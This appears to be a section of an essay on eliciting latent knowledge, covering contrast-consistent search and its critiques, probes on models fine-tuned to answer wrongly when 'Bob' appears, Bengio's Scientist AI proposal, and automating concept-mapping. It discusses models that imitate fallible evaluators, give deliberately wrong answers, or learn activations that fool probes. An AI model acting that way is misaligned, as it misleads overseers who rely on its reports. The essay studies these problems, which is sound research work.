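Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, applies a consistency check to a network's activations. It turns each question into two statements, such as "Is the milk cold? Yes" and "Is the milk cold? No". A probe reads the activations for each statement and outputs the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that they are true. Nobody tells the probe the right answers. Instead, training minimises

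(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe that always answers ½. Across ten sets of questions, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the language models' answers.

However, the formula doesn't test whether the probe's answers are true, so a probe that calls every true statement false and every false statement true also gets a perfect score. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe could score just as well by tracking any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, it could answer "yes" with certainty to every question that mentions an animal and "no" to all the others. In their experiments, the probe sometimes tracked a prominent feature of the text, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found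 that probes meant to detect a model's beliefs could fail on simple variations such as negated statements.

These objections seem decisive against using consistency as the only test. An evaluation simulator, for example, will give consistent answers if the person it imitates holds consistent beliefs, including answers about a leaking fridge whose display shows "on".

### Evidence from inside the network

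The impossibility theorem covers training methods that depend only on behaviour, so an evaluator may do better by examining the network's activations. Alex Mallen and colleagues tested this with language models fine-tuned to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Encouragingly, linear probes could usually recover the right answer from the activations even when the model gave a wrong one.

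The probes needed labelled examples, though, and people can label only the questions they can answer. On those questions, "the milk is cold" and "a person would think the milk is cold" are nearly always both true or both false. A probe trained on them could learn to detect either one, for the same reason that training could produce either an honest system or a simulator.

Activations can still help the evaluator. If a network stores both quantities separately, two probes may give the same answers to every labelled question but different answers about a new fridge. That difference would be a reason to inspect the fridge, even if nobody knew which probe was right. Friedl and colleagues suggest also using such methods to give feedback during training, but the network could then learn to produce activations that score well on the probe without becoming more honest.

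### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that explains its data and answers questions with probabilities but doesn't pursue goals. If the training text contains a claim X, the system treats "someone wrote X" as an observation and X itself as a latent variable that may have helped to cause that observation. According to *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, contested claims enter the data only as facts about who said what.

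Suppose half of all old fridges have enough coolant. A technician writes "coolant fine" for 90 per cent of the fridges that have enough, and also for 60 per cent of those that don't, because checking takes time. The technician therefore writes it 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75 per cent of the time, and a language model that imitates technicians would learn to write it equally often. Scientist AI should instead infer that a fridge with this note has a 0.45/0.75 = 60 per cent probability of having enough coolant.

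The notes alone aren't enough to work out the figures of 90 and 60 per cent used in the calculation. The same 75 per cent would result if technicians always told the truth and three quarters of fridges had enough coolant. Direct measurements of some fridges would help. Without them, the answer depends on the prior, the probabilities that the system gives to theories before seeing any data.

In the 2025 proposal, a theory's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. If two theories explain the data equally well and one is 10 bits longer, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the other's weight. The length depends on the language used for the theories, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language is an important question. In a language with short words for "hot" and "Minnesotan" but none for "rainy", the theory that favours Minnesotan weather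 could be the shorter one. More data usually corrects a poor prior eventually, but not when two theories make the same predictions about everything anyone records.

They argue that more computing power would make the system more accurate, because its training objective has a single best solution: the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data. More computing power brings the system closer to the posterior, but doesn't make the posterior match the world. With limited computing power, the system may also fail to find some good theories.

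Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call the system honest if it approximates the posterior and isn't influenced by the effects its answers would have, so an honest system can be wrong. Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause serious harm by underestimating danger in a coordinated way. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it doesn't show that answers about hidden facts will be accurate.

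In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research, Bengio claims that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie, and that people could trust its confident answers. He grants that this doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He also expects the system to handle properties it has never observed, because people can express them in ordinary language. This is plausible for familiar properties, but the system might use the same words for a different concept. For example, a latent variable labelled "the coolant is fine" might track whether a competent technician would be satisfied.

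Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. Whether the theorem applies in practice depends on how the developers prepare the data, because a person or program has to decide which records count as direct observations. If that person or program records "the fridge is cooling" as a fact whenever the display shows "on", it acts as the fallible evaluator, and the system will learn its mistakes. Recording only what the display shows avoids this error, but the system then has to infer from other evidence whether the fridge is cooling. Bengio and colleagues state what this step must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

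### Can the search for our concepts be automated?

The proposals so far all need a way to connect a system's variables with human concepts. Ideally, a program could find the connection from a limited number of labelled examples. It would receive a trained predictor and the correct answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, for easy cases, such as those where nobody has tampered with the camera. It would then search the predictor's internal calculations for something that answers the same question in harder cases.

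To be trustworthy, the method should never output "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may output "no" when the answer is uncertain. To be useful, it should correctly output "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. Together, these requirements arguably demand too much. Any new "yes" must be correct, so the evaluator can add that case to the easy set, train another predictor and run the method again. If the evaluator can always find a suitable predictor, the process stops only when the method answers every case correctly.

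A small set of easy labels would then settle how a concept applies in situations nobody had imagined, which seems wrong because extending a concept can depend on what people care about. Suppose a machine rearranged a diamond into its exact mirror image. Most owners would still call it their diamond. If a surgical robot did the same to a dog, the dog would look healthy but starve, because its body couldn't digest ordinary food, whose molecules have the opposite handedness. Labels for ordinary diamonds and dogs don't seem to contain the information that mirroring matters for a dog but not for a diamond.

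The argument does not prove impossibility, because repeated progress need not reach every case. For example, a method that classifies essays of up to 100,000 characters could learn to ignore one extra space at the end, then two, then three, and so on forever, without being able to classify a longer essay. The argument also assumes that a suitable new predictor exists at every stage. This is a strong assumption, and it may be why the conclusion is so surprising.

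Demanding certainty is unrealistic too. Even if each round had only a 1 per cent chance of adding a wrong answer, the risk would build up over many rounds. An evaluator could accept a new case only when two methods both output "yes". If their errors were independent, this would reduce a 1 per cent error rate to 0.01 per cent. But if both methods rely on the same camera, the same photograph could make both wrong.

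A more direct objection to automation is that two different concepts can agree on every easy case. A method that must never return a false "yes" would have to return "no" wherever they disagree. Taken strictly, this objection would also rule out learning to tell cats from dogs, because countless strange rules fit any finite set of labelled pictures. Inductive biases let people and machines learn such concepts anyway, but don't guarantee that the method will never return a false "yes".

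A more promising goal is a method that can also return "unclear". A planner could then choose plans that leave the diamond unmistakably in the vault, and nobody would have to decide whether diamond dust counts. The method would still need to identify which cases are unclear, and this may again depend on what people value. For example, someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing unclear about the dog's health after surgery.
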